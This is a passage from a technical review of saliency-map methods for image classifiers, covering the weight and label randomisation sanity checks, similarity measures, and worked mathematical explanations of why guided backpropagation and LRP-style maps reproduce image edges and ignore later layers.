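| CIFAR-10: ROAD | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Imagenette: accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| Imagenette: Gini index | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Imagenette: Relative Output Stability | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
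| Imagenette: ROAD | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

On Imagenette, the combined method lowers accuracy by almost 30 percentage points and increases sparsity only very slightly. On CIFAR-10, smoothing recovers only 0.01 of the 0.22 in stability lost in adversarial training, although Bhusal and colleagues say that it restores the lost stability. The ordinary network has the best Relative Output Stability on all three datasets.

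That measure may be unfair to adversarial training because it divides by the change in class scores, which adversarial training reduces. The result can be larger even if the map is no less stable. When Bhusal and colleagues added noise to images and compared the maps directly, using the structural similarity index (SSIM), adversarial training made the maps more stable and smoothing improved them further. This fits the view that the fine structure in an ordinary network's map reflects real sensitivity to small changes, and shrinks when training reduces that sensitivity.

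They also asked 65 graduate students with computer vision experience to rate plain gradient maps for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 images on a five-point scale. The average rating for whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision was 2.08 for ordinary training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 with smoothing added. In a side-by-side comparison, 58% chose the smoothed network's map as the easiest to understand, and 15% chose the ordinary network's.

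The students also reported more trust in the smoothed network's classifications, rating it 3.14 on average against 2.02 for the ordinary network. But the smoothed network makes about twice as many mistakes on both datasets. Their ratings are good evidence that the maps are more readable, but not that the maps helped them judge the network.

### Structure that the softmax cancels

The fine structure could be true of the class score and still have no effect on the network's decisions. The reason is the cancellation that Srinivas and Fleuret pointed out, mentioned earlier. For two classes with scores f₁ and f₂, adding the same function g of the image to both gives

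e^(f₁ + g) / (e^(f₁ + g) + e^(f₂ + g)) = e^g · e^f₁ / (e^g · (e^f₁ + e^f₂)) = e^f₁ / (e^f₁ + e^f₂).

The factor e^g cancels, whatever g is. Suppose an eight-pixel classifier has f₁ = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ and f₂ = x₅ + x₆ + x₇ + x₈, and let g = 5(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄ + x₅ − x₆ + x₇ − x₈). The gradient for the first class changes as follows:

- without g: (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0)
- with g: (6, −4, 6, −4, 5, −5, 5, −5)

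The first gradient shows clearly that the left half of the image supports the class. The second is dominated by an alternating pattern that doesn't affect any prediction. Subtracting the other class's gradient removes the pattern and gives (1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1) in both cases. Such a pattern can therefore appear in a map of a single class score, but not in a map of the difference between two class scores.

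*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) shows the effect on VGG19, an ImageNet classifier. An alteration that leaves the network's probabilities unchanged makes Grad-CAM maps computed from class scores highlight the upper left corner of the image, but does not change maps computed from the probabilities.

Ordinary training is unlikely to create such a large common term by accident. Each step pushes the class scores up or down by amounts that add up to zero. If the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the first class is correct, the pushes are proportional to +0.3, −0.2 and −0.1. Under simple gradient descent, the average of the last layer's weights across classes therefore stays at its random starting value. A common term can still change as the earlier layers change, but enlarging it does not directly reduce the loss.

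Using probabilities doesn't solve every problem either. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that adding a tiny, rapid wave to the network's error, or loss, can greatly change the gradient, because differentiation amplifies the wave as it would in the class score. So two networks with almost the same loss on every image can have very different maps.

If a network's decisions don't determine its gradients, something else must explain why the gradients of real networks show recognisable objects. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the class scores contain an implicit model of what images look like. The softmax formula follows if e^f₁ is proportional to the joint probability of the image and the first label. On that reading, the gradient shows which changes would make the image more typical of the class, rather than what separates the class from others. A gradient could highlight a bird's outline because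 birds have outlines, even if the network tells two species apart by beak colour.

They tested the idea with an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One version had an extra training term, called score matching, that improves the implicit image model, and another had a term that makes it worse. A third had a simple penalty on the size of the gradient. To judge the image models, they started from random inputs, followed the gradient to raise a class score, and checked how often a separate classifier assigned the result to that class:

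| Training | Test accuracy | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Penalty on gradient size | 76.60% | 80.07% |
| Reverse of score matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |

The networks with better image models also had clearer gradient maps, and the network with the worst image model had the noisiest map. This supports the hypothesis, but the gradient penalty did better than score matching even though it wasn't designed to improve the image model. Smaller and steadier gradients may directly make the maps clearer and also improve the generated images.

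Srinivas and Fleuret also replaced the lowest-ranked pixels in an image with its average value and checked whether the ordinary network still classified it correctly. Rankings from the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks worked better than rankings from the ordinary network's own gradients. A map from a different network can therefore score better on a pixel-removal test, so a good score doesn't establish that the map describes the network being tested. They advise practitioners to avoid class-score gradients where possible, or to use them only with networks trained in one of those two ways.

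### Feature leakage

Gradients can also mislead at a larger scale, by highlighting the wrong part of an image. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) tests the common assumption that pixels with larger gradients matter more for the prediction. Its test, DiffROAR, ranks pixels by gradient size and trains one new network on images that keep only the highest-ranked pixels and another on images that keep only the lowest-ranked. The score is the first network's accuracy minus the second's, and it should be clearly positive if the assumption holds. Across four image datasets, the gradients of ordinary networks often violated the assumption, while those of adversarially trained networks generally satisfied it.

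Experiments on BlockMNIST, an artificial dataset, suggest a possible reason. Each image has a top block and a bottom block, one containing a handwritten digit that identifies the class and the other an uninformative pattern. An ordinary network's gradient highlights both blocks, even though only one is useful. The 2021 paper calls this "feature leakage", because the map for one image also marks the places where the useful feature appears in other images. It proves that leakage occurs in a simplified version of the task, for very wide networks with one hidden layer.

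For example, let t and b be the strength of the digit signal in the top and bottom blocks, and let the score be S = t + b. For an image with its digit at the top, (t, b) = (1, 0), but the gradient is (1, 1). The gradient's second value is correct because a digit at the bottom would also raise the score. A user who wants to know which block determined this prediction needs each block's contribution to the score, which gradient × input gives here as (1, 0).

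Blurring the map would not remove the error, because the error covers a whole block. A smooth gradient map can still highlight part of the image that played no role in the classification.

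## What happens to the maps when the weights or the labels are randomised?

Adebayo and colleagues showed in 2018 that replacing a network's learned weights with random numbers changes its plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps but leaves its guided backpropagation maps almost the same. Training works by changing the weights, so a map that looks the same with and without the learned weights can't show what the network has learned or help anyone debug the network.

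The plain gradient of a linear classifier is just its weights, so new weights always give a new map. The effect is harder to predict in a deep network. Adebayo and colleagues studied it by randomising the weights and, in a separate test, the training labels.

### The weight randomisation test

The main experiment used Inception v3, whose top five predictions included the right label for 93.9% of ImageNet test images. Adebayo and colleagues first computed maps with the trained weights. They then randomised the network block by block in 17 steps, working from the output layer towards the input, and recomputed the maps after each step. In this procedure, which they call cascading randomisation, each step reset all of a block's filter weights, biases and batch-normalisation values, so nothing learned remained at the end.

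In a second version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others trained. This makes it easier to tell which layers a map depends on than in the cascade, where each step also includes the effects of earlier steps.

They repeated the test on small networks for MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST. A network with two convolutional layers classified 99.2% of MNIST test images correctly, and a fully connected network classified 98.7% correctly. They drew the new weights from a normal distribution without its extreme values, and got the same results with a uniform distribution.

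### The label randomisation test

For the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 8. They trained a network on these labels until it gave the assigned label for more than 95% of the training images. Shuffled labels have no relation to the images, so the network could only memorise them, and its accuracy on new images was no better than chance. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels, on the same images. They ran this test on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST but not on ImageNet.

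"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" gives the example of CT scans. If a map stays the same when the model is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it can't explain how a scan relates to its correct diagnosis.

### How the test measures similarity

Adebayo and colleagues rescaled every map to run from −1 to 1, then compared the maps by eye and with four measures. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that the minimum and maximum of a map vary a lot between methods, which makes this rescaling a poor basis for comparing methods.

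Two of the measures are versions of the Spearman correlation, which compares the order of the pixels. It ranks the pixels in each map from the lowest value to the highest and, if there are no ties, equals

1 − 6 · (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of pixels. The result is 1 if the order is the same in both maps, −1 if it is reversed, and about 0 if the maps are unrelated. One version uses the signed values and the other uses absolute values.

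For example, suppose a map is (4, −3, 2, −1) before randomisation and (4, 3, −2, −1) after it. The absolute values are the same, so their rank correlation is 1. With signs, the ranks are (4, 1, 3, 2) and (4, 3, 1, 2), and the correlation is 1 − 6·8/60 = 0.2. A greyscale picture of the absolute values would be the same before and after, although two of the four pixels have changed sign.

The absolute version also gives high values when both maps are zero at the same pixels. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) show this effect for integrated gradients on MNIST. Nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black, and with a black baseline those pixels get zero attribution whatever the weights are. Two maps that share zeros at 80% of their pixels and are otherwise unrelated have a correlation of about 0.98. When they left out the black pixels, the correlation between the trained and randomised networks' maps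 fell to about 0.4. When they kept all the pixels but used signed values, it fell to 0.0.

They were replying to an earlier workshop paper by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, which concluded that networks with random weights and networks with learned weights produce similar maps. The signed correlation is one reason the later paper's conclusion was more mixed.

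The third measure, SSIM, compares the maps one small window at a time. For two windows with means m₁ and m₂, variances v₁ and v₂, and covariance k, it is

SSIM = (2m₁m₂ + c₁)(2k + c₂) / ((m₁² + m₂² + c₁)(v₁ + v₂ + c₂)),

where c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The final score is the average over all windows, which were 5 pixels wide in these tests. Two blank windows score 1, so maps that are blank over the same large area can get a high score even if they differ everywhere else.

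The fourth measure uses histograms of oriented gradients (HOG). It divides each map into cells of 16 by 16 pixels and records how strongly the values in each cell change in each direction. The score is the Pearson correlation between the two maps' histograms. The histograms don't record where in a cell a change occurs. The standard software, which Adebayo and colleagues used, also treats a step from dark to light the same as a step from light to dark, so a map and its negative have identical histograms.

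To check how unrelated maps would score, they compared 50 gradient maps with random static. All four measures averaged within 0.002 of zero. But static has no blank areas and no trace of a photograph, so this check doesn't show how two unrelated maps would score if both contained the outline of the same object.

### Results by method

When Adebayo and colleagues randomised the layers in a cascade, the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps did not change on any network or dataset they tested. These maps also stayed almost the same when they randomised any single layer on its own. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed.

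Adebayo and colleagues took a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays and randomised all the weights in a copy of it. The guided backpropagation maps from the two networks were virtually indistinguishable. A doctor couldn't tell from such a map whether the network had learned anything.

| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels | Verdict in the 2018 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
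| Plain gradient | Map changes | Map changes substantially | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and becomes more disconnected | Pass |
| SmoothGrad | Not discussed separately | Map changes substantially | No separate verdict |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Object stays visible, but signed correlation falls to about zero | Signs change, but the object stays visible | Mixed |
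| Guided backpropagation | No change | Map changes, but still looks plausible | Fail |
| Guided Grad-CAM | No change | Not discussed separately | Fail |

Grad-CAM's pass is less clear than the table suggests. On Inception v3, its SSIM stayed about as high as it did for the two methods that failed. This may be because Grad-CAM's final ReLU leaves large parts of many maps blank, and blank windows score 1.

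The label test also gives weaker evidence against guided backpropagation than the weight test does, because the method's maps changed when the labels were shuffled. Adebayo and colleagues object that the map for a digit still gave positive values to most of the digit, so a person could easily accept it as an explanation. This worry is reasonable, but it concerns how people read the map and doesn't support the abstract's statement that some methods are "independent both of the model and of the data generating process".

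The passes in the label test are also open to some doubt, because the test compares two separately trained networks. Two such networks might give somewhat different maps even if both had learned from the true labels. The 2018 paper describes no comparison between two networks trained on true labels, so it is unclear how much of the change came from shuffling the labels.

### Integrated gradients and gradient × input

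With integrated gradients and gradient × input, the maps look similar before and after randomisation, but their signs do not match. In one example from Inception v3, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks had random weights. The maps were also similar by absolute Spearman correlation, SSIM and HOG, but the signed Spearman correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. On that measure, both methods gave the same results as the plain gradient.

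Whether these two methods pass therefore depends on how someone uses the map. The signs, which show which pixels raise the score and which lower it, differ between the trained and randomised networks. But a greyscale picture of absolute values shows much the same object for the two networks, largely because both methods multiply by the image. Colouring positive and negative values differently makes the change easier to see, but Adebayo and colleagues found that the shape of the object still stood out in the label test.

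Later summaries often leave out this mixed result. Sarpong and Commey cite the 2018 paper as evidence that gradient × input and integrated gradients pass both tests. They also cite it as evidence that the deconvnet fails, although the paper did not test the deconvnet.

### SmoothGrad

Sarpong and Commey also credit SmoothGrad with passing both tests, but the text of the 2018 paper discusses its results only for shuffled labels. More recent figures come from *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease detection. It ran the cascade on a classifier of plant photographs, using 40 images of apple plants. These are the Spearman correlations with the original maps:

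| Layers with random weights | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Output classifier | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Also the last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Also the next four blocks | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Also the next four | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Also the next four | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

Randomising the weights in the top two parts of the network barely changed the SmoothGrad maps, even though a network with a random output classifier makes useless predictions. A SmoothGrad map would therefore be a poor tool for finding a fault in the classifier.

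*FedXCrop* concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails, and that much of its map comes from low-level image structure rather than what the classifier learned. The second claim is too strong, because with the whole network random, SmoothGrad's correlation was 0.26, not far above Grad-CAM's 0.18. The figures better fit a map that depends mainly on the weights in the middle of the network and only slightly on those at the top. They come from one network and one small set of images, so they don't show how SmoothGrad behaves in general.

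### What the tests can rule out

Adebayo and colleagues present the tests as a way to reject a method for a particular task. For every method, some changes to the network or data don't affect the maps, and if the task depends on one of those changes, the method is unsuitable. A method that fails the weight test can't help debug a network, and one that fails the label test can't explain how the images relate to their labels. Maps from a method that fails might still be useful to someone who only wants to know what a network's architecture does to an image before training.

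The paper presents itself as a step towards more rigorous evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods". It doesn't claim that passing the tests makes a method's maps faithful. A method that returned new random static each time would pass both tests, because its maps would change completely, but they would contain no information about the network.

The tests also don't separate the fine detail in a map from its broad pattern, because none of the four measures does so. Although the plain gradient passes, we therefore can't tell whether its fine detail depends on the learned weights in a useful way, or whether a blurred version of the map would also pass.

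### Newer classifiers

The 2018 experiments used convolutional and fully connected networks. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, ran a variant of the weight test that included vision transformers. They randomised ten layers chosen at random and measured the change in the map as 1 minus the absolute value of its correlation with the original. A score of 0 means that the maps match perfectly, apart from a possible reversal of sign, and 1 means that they are unrelated. They used photographs of cats and dogs, with 32 images for each of three random seeds. These are some of their results:

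| Network | Plain gradient | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained from scratch | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| DenseNet-121, trained from scratch | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| ViT-B/16, pretrained | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| ViT-L/16, pretrained | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.57 |

All three methods depended on the learned weights in every network, and the plain gradient always changed more than Grad-CAM. This agrees with the two passes in the 2018 paper and extends them to transformers. The scores are less useful for comparing networks, because ten layers are a much larger share of a shallow network than of a deep one. They also can't be compared directly with scores from the end of the cascade, where no learned weights remain.

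A map can also stay similar while the calculation behind it changes. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes the backward pass as a set of weighted routes from the output to the pixels, and measures the distance between the routes in two networks. In the cascade, this distance separated trained networks from randomised ones even where their maps looked alike. The backward pass contained information about the weights that was lost when the routes were summed into one value per pixel.

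### Object detectors

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) extends both tests to networks that draw boxes around objects and label them. It tests guided backpropagation, integrated gradients, and a SmoothGrad version of each. The weight test covers three detectors and 15 photographs.

Besides measuring SSIM, they judged the maps from fully randomised detectors by eye. A map gained points if, for example, its texture had changed, and lost points if it looked like the output of an edge detector or contained artefacts such as checkerboards. A higher score means that the map is more sensitive to the weights:

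| Detector | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD512 | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

The SmoothGrad versions got the same scores. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the result depends more on the detector than on the method. The high score for guided backpropagation on EfficientDet-D0 is weak evidence for this, though, because guided backpropagation differs from the plain gradient only at ReLUs. That detector has none, so the two methods are identical on it, as the researchers note.

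Guided backpropagation scored low on Faster R-CNN because randomising the weights produced a checkerboard pattern in the maps, which SSIM counted as similarity even where the pattern had shifted.

Padmanabhan and colleagues ran the label test on only one detector, a version of SSD trained to find marine debris. They trained a second copy with random labels and noise added to the box positions. The maps from the two copies differed for every method, although for some objects the difference was only in intensity and texture. They say that only EfficientDet-D0 passes both tests, but they describe no label test for that detector.

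## Why do some maps barely change, and why do they look like edge drawings?

A saliency map can look much the same after the weights change if much of its structure comes from the input image. Convolution and ReLUs can turn edges in the image into edges in the gradient, even with random filters. Methods that multiply by the input copy the image into the map directly. Guided backpropagation partly rebuilds the image by discarding negative values in the backward pass. Some related methods lose nearly all the information from the later layers.

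### Edges from convolution and ReLUs

Adebayo and colleagues explain edge-like maps with a very small network. It slides one filter over a greyscale image, applies a ReLU at every position and adds up the results. For a single row of pixels and a filter with weights (p, q, r), the score is

S = Σ ReLU(p·xᵢ₋₁ + q·xᵢ + r·xᵢ₊₁ + b),

where b is a bias. Each pixel xⱼ appears in three neighbouring terms of the sum. Let aᵢ be 1 if the ReLU at position i is on and 0 if it is off. Then

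∂S/∂xⱼ = r·aⱼ₋₁ + q·aⱼ + p·aⱼ₊₁.

The gradient at a pixel is therefore a sum of filter weights, and the image affects it only by switching the three nearest ReLUs on or off.

Take the row 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, the filter (−1, 2, −1) and a bias of 0.1. Leaving out the two end pixels, which have only one neighbour, the results are:

| Position | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
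| Brightness | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Input to the ReLU | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.9 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Gradient | 0 | 1 | −2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In a flat region, all three ReLUs that cover a pixel are on, and their weights cancel (−1 + 2 − 1 = 0). Only the ReLU at the last dark position is off, because the bright pixel next to it makes its input negative. Without its contribution, the weights no longer cancel at the three pixels it covers. The gradient is 1, −2, 1 at those pixels and zero everywhere else, so the map shows only the edge.

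The filter (−1, 2, −1) is a simple edge detector, but a random filter can also mark the edge. With (2, 1, −2) and the same bias, the ReLUs at positions 4 and 5 are off, and the gradient at positions 2 to 7 is 1, −1, −2, 2, 3, 1. The gradient is now 1, the sum of the weights, in flat regions, and differs from 1 around the edge. But with (1, 1, 1), every ReLU stays on and the gradient is 3 at all six positions, so the map doesn't show the edge.

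Adebayo and colleagues ran the two-dimensional version with a random filter. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all behaved like edge detectors. They conclude that the convolutional structure is responsible and suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks. They also cite work showing that a randomly initialised network, fitted to a single picture, could remove noise from it or fill in missing parts. An architecture can evidently impose a lot of image structure before any training on a dataset.

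Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient give the same map on this small network, so we can't use it to explain why guided backpropagation fails the weight randomisation test and the plain gradient passes. The maps match because the score is the sum of the ReLU outputs, so every ReLU receives a backward signal of 1 and there are no negative signals for guided backpropagation to block.

The difference appears once each position has its own output weight, as in most classifiers. With the same filter (−1, 2, −1) and output weights 1, −2, 1, 3, −1, 2, 1, −1 at the eight positions, the plain gradient at positions 2 to 7 becomes −6, 4, 0, −4, 4, 1. The same ReLU is off, but the varying weights hide the edge.

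### Multiplying by the input

In methods that multiply the gradient by the input, such as gradient × input, the image can dominate the gradient. Suppose an image has eight pixels with value 0 and two with value 1. The gradient at the two bright pixels is (0.2, 0.9) before randomisation and (−0.9, 0.2) afterwards. At the other eight pixels, the product is 0 both before and after, whatever the gradient is there.

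In absolute values, the two bright pixels have swapped places in the ranking, but the Spearman correlation between the maps is still 0.975. The eight zeros share the rank 4.5, and the bright pixels have ranks 9 and 10. The squared distances of these ranks from their average, 5.5, add up to 40.5, and 40 of that comes from the gap between the zeros and the bright pixels. The swap only changes the remaining 0.5 to −0.5, so the correlation is (40 − 0.5)/40.5. With signs kept, the correlation is only 0.11.

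The black background of an MNIST digit has the same effect, so the map keeps the digit's shape when the weights change. Adebayo and colleagues tested this by multiplying one image by two unrelated sets of random numbers and comparing the products. The structure of the image dominated the products, especially when most pixels were zero.

The effect is weaker in photographs because few of their pixels are exactly zero. If a random gradient has the same typical size everywhere, the typical size of the gradient times the input at each pixel is proportional to the pixel's value. Where the photograph jumps from 0.1 to 0.9, the product becomes about nine times as large. The map is therefore a grainy copy of the photograph, so the outline of a bird can remain visible after several blocks of the network are randomised.

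### How guided backpropagation redraws the image

Guided backpropagation never multiplies by the image, so its maps must resemble the photograph for another reason. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) gives one for a network with a single layer of many random filters. In this network, the class score is a weighted sum of the filters' outputs, with a separate random weight for each filter at each position.

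For a small image patch y and a filter w, guided backpropagation adds w to the map if w·y is positive, which turns the ReLU on, and the output weight is also positive. Nie and colleagues call the second condition the "backward ReLU".

Every filter with a positive w·y points at least partly in the direction of the patch. Random filters point equally in all directions, so the parts of these filters at right angles to the patch cancel out on average. The parts along the patch are all positive and add up. If the weights have standard deviation c, and filters that are off count as zero, the average filter is

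(c/√(2π)) · y/‖y‖,

which is a rescaled copy of the patch. The backward ReLU ensures that the method adds these filters and never subtracts them. Overlapping the patches then gives approximately the original image, provided that the patches have similar overall strength.

A patch of two pixels, y = (2, 1), shows the effect with only a few filters. Let the filters be (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, −1) and the negatives of these four. Only the four listed have a positive w·y. Here are the maps for two opposite sets of output weights:

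| Output weights of the four active filters | Plain gradient | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| +1, +1, −1, −1 | (−1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| −1, −1, +1, +1 | (1, −1) | (2, 0) |

Reversing the output weights reverses the plain gradient completely, but the guided backpropagation map points in roughly the same direction as the patch with either set of weights. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. The guided maps have cosine similarities of 0.95 and 0.89 with the patch, while the plain gradients have −0.32 and 0.32.

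For the plain gradient, positive and negative output weights cancel on average, and Nie and colleagues prove that with many filters the map approaches random noise. The deconvnet also gives noise in this network. It keeps the backward ReLU but ignores whether w·y is positive, so it includes filters that point away from the patch, and these cancel the others. With max-pooling added, the signal returns only through the selected responses, which are usually positive, so the deconvnet behaves much like guided backpropagation. The match is imperfect, which Nie and colleagues suggest may cause the texture-like artefacts in deconvnet maps.

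Recovery also depends on local connections. A filter that covers 3 by 3 colour pixels has only 27 weights, so bringing the estimation error below 0.1 takes at most about a thousand random filters. A fully connected layer has to recover the whole image at once. In one comparison, a convolutional network with 64 filters produced a better picture than a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units, even though the fully connected network had a smaller image to recover.

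The proof assumes Gaussian weights, but its reasoning only requires that filters be equally likely to point in any direction. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) prove this more general version in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* and extend it to other methods, including RectGrad. On VGG16, random weights from a different distribution with the same symmetry gave about as good a match to the image as Gaussian weights did. Weights spread uniformly between −1 and 1, which lack that symmetry, did much worse.

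### From a full picture to an edge drawing

Guided backpropagation recovers fine detail from the whole photograph when the network's weights are random, but mainly the edges of the object after training. Nie and colleagues attribute the change to trained filters no longer pointing in all directions. Filters in the first layer respond mainly to edges, so smooth patches activate few of them and drop out of the map. Later convolutional layers remove more patches, including much of the background.

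A trained network's guided backpropagation map resembles the output of an edge detector but isn't quite the same. Nie and colleagues compared it with the output of a filter that subtracts each pixel's left neighbour from it. The two pictures looked very similar, but guided backpropagation left out some background that the filter kept. Adebayo and colleagues blanked out everything in a photograph except its edges, and the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps looked much the same as before.

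Guided backpropagation must then depend on some of the learned weights. Nie and colleagues gave VGG-16 its trained weights up to a chosen layer and random weights after it. The maps lost more background with each additional trained convolutional layer, but using trained weights in the final fully connected layers made almost no difference. Randomising only the first convolutional layer blurred the map.

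This conflicts with the 2018 finding that guided backpropagation maps did not change even when the whole network was random. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, report that they confirmed a bug in the code behind that finding, which had kept the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical when the early layers changed. The comparison of bone X-rays also randomised every layer, so the same bug may have affected it. Guided backpropagation still ignores the later layers, including the one that separates the classes, which is a narrower finding but still a damaging one.

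The later layers can still affect the maps. When Zheng and colleagues set most of the weights in the top layers to zero instead of randomising them, the maps lost much of their content. Unlike randomising the weights, this leaves too few active routes for the image to get through.

These results cast doubt on an earlier use of the method. Grün and colleagues drew guided backpropagation maps of a wombat and a space shuttle for four ImageNet classifiers, whose error rates ranged from 41.8% for AlexNet to 23.4% for ResNet-101. The more accurate networks had sharper maps, which Grün and colleagues took as an example of how such pictures help explain performance. But the networks also differ in architecture. For example, AlexNet's first filters are 11 pixels wide and VGG-16's are 3, which could affect sharpness regardless of what the networks had learned.

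### How later layers drop out

Sixt and colleagues found that several other methods also ignore the later layers. One is LRP-α1β0, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation that shares each unit's relevance only among the inputs that contributed to it positively. Deep Taylor decomposition and Excitation BP, which also divide up a score layer by layer, use the same rule. Under this rule, each layer's backward step multiplies the signal by a matrix with no negative entries.

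Under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches rank one, which means that all its columns point in the same direction. Multiplying any vector by a rank-one matrix gives a result along that direction, so the later layers can change only the map's overall scale or sign.

Suppose every layer multiplies the signal by the 2 × 2 matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). The backward pass starts from (1, 0) for a cat and (0, 1) for a dog. The two pixels then receive these shares of the total:

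| Number of layers | Map for "cat" | Map for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7%, 33.3% | 33.3%, 66.7% |
| 2 | 55.6%, 44.4% | 44.4%, 55.6% |
| 3 | 51.9%, 48.1% | 48.1%, 51.9% |
| 4 | 50.6%, 49.4% | 49.4%, 50.6% |

After four layers the two maps are almost the same, because each multiplication replaces the columns with positive mixtures of the previous ones. If you draw the columns as arrows, a positive mixture of two arrows points somewhere between them, so the angle between the columns keeps shrinking.

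The theorem requires the matrices to converge to a limit, and it excludes limits in which a column is zero or two columns are at right angles. The identity matrix, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), is excluded because it never mixes the two pixels. The theorem concerns an infinite chain of layers, but convergence can be fast. In a simulation with layers the size of those in VGG-16, matrices with only positive entries converged to a single direction, to within the computer's precision, after seven multiplications.

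Negative entries can stop the columns from lining up, but they don't always. The matrix with rows (1, −1) and (1, 1) has columns at right angles, and they stay at right angles however many times the matrix is multiplied by itself. With rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2), the columns approach opposite directions, so the maps for the two classes end up differing only in sign.

Sixt and colleagues measured the effect in trained networks by sending two unrelated random vectors back from the final layer and comparing the results. If a method has lost the information from later layers, the cosine similarity between the two results approaches 1. They used 200 images and five random vectors per image. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, LRP-α1β0, guided backpropagation, the deconvnet and RectGrad all reached at least 0.99. The theorem doesn't cover the last three, because their matrices contain negative weights, but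 they showed the same loss in the experiment.

Among the layer-by-layer methods that Sixt and colleagues tested, only gradient × input (in its LRP form) and DeepLIFT did not lose the information. DeepLIFT tracks positive and negative contributions separately but lets each feed into the other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT lost the information too. By their analysis, the problem also does not affect the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients or Grad-CAM, none of which applies a modified rule at every layer. Sarpong and Commey list modified backward rules in general as a cause of failed randomisation tests, which is too broad given the result for DeepLIFT.

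Changing the rule only near the output solves only part of the problem. A common hybrid uses the LRP form of gradient × input in the fully connected layers and a positive-weighted rule in the convolutional layers. Its maps for VGG-16 did change when the weights changed, but changing the top layers mostly brightened or dimmed whole regions and left the detail inside them the same. Someone who saw the bright region move could easily assume that the detail also reflected the network's decision.

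Newer results show the same pattern. Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, split a trained VGG16 into two networks with no negative weights, whose outputs differ by exactly the original class score. They applied LRP to the split network and called the result SplitLRP. These are the similarities between maps before and after they randomised the last three layers:

| Method | Signed Spearman correlation | SSIM |
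|---|---|---|
| Deconvnet | 0.999 | 0.481 |
| SplitLRP, from an early layer | 1.000 | 0.471 |
| Plain gradient | 0.416 | 0.353 |
| Gradient × input | 0.082 | 0.621 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.102 | 0.584 |

The deconvnet and SplitLRP kept the pixels in almost exactly the same order. Gradient × input and integrated gradients did not keep the order but had the highest SSIM, as you would expect if the photograph is visible in both maps. The plain gradient's correlation of 0.416 may result from the common practice of taking absolute values, which hides changes of sign.

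Convergence to rank one explains why the pattern in SplitLRP's maps stays the same. Zimmermann and Loho attribute the result to gradients that grow very large when no weights are negative, but growth alone can't explain it, because a rank correlation ignores the size of the values.

Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, treat the insensitivity of LRP as a form of robustness. They prove that for one family of rules, which includes LRP-α1β0, the limits on a map's values don't depend on the size of the network's weights. They say this explains why the maps change so little under randomisation. But limits on the values don't determine their pattern. Under LRP-α1β0, the shares can't be negative and must add up to 1, which allows both (1, 0) and (0, 1).

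### Edges from the image, grain from the weights

Guided backpropagation and plain gradient maps both contain a lot of fine detail, and on ResNet50 the guided maps have the higher Expected Frequency. But the detail in guided maps comes from the image, so it remains when the weights change, while the detail in plain gradients comes from the weights and does not. For the two-pixel patch, averaging the plain gradients for the two opposite sets of output weights gives (0, 0). Averaging the guided backpropagation maps gives (1.5, 0.5), which has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the patch.

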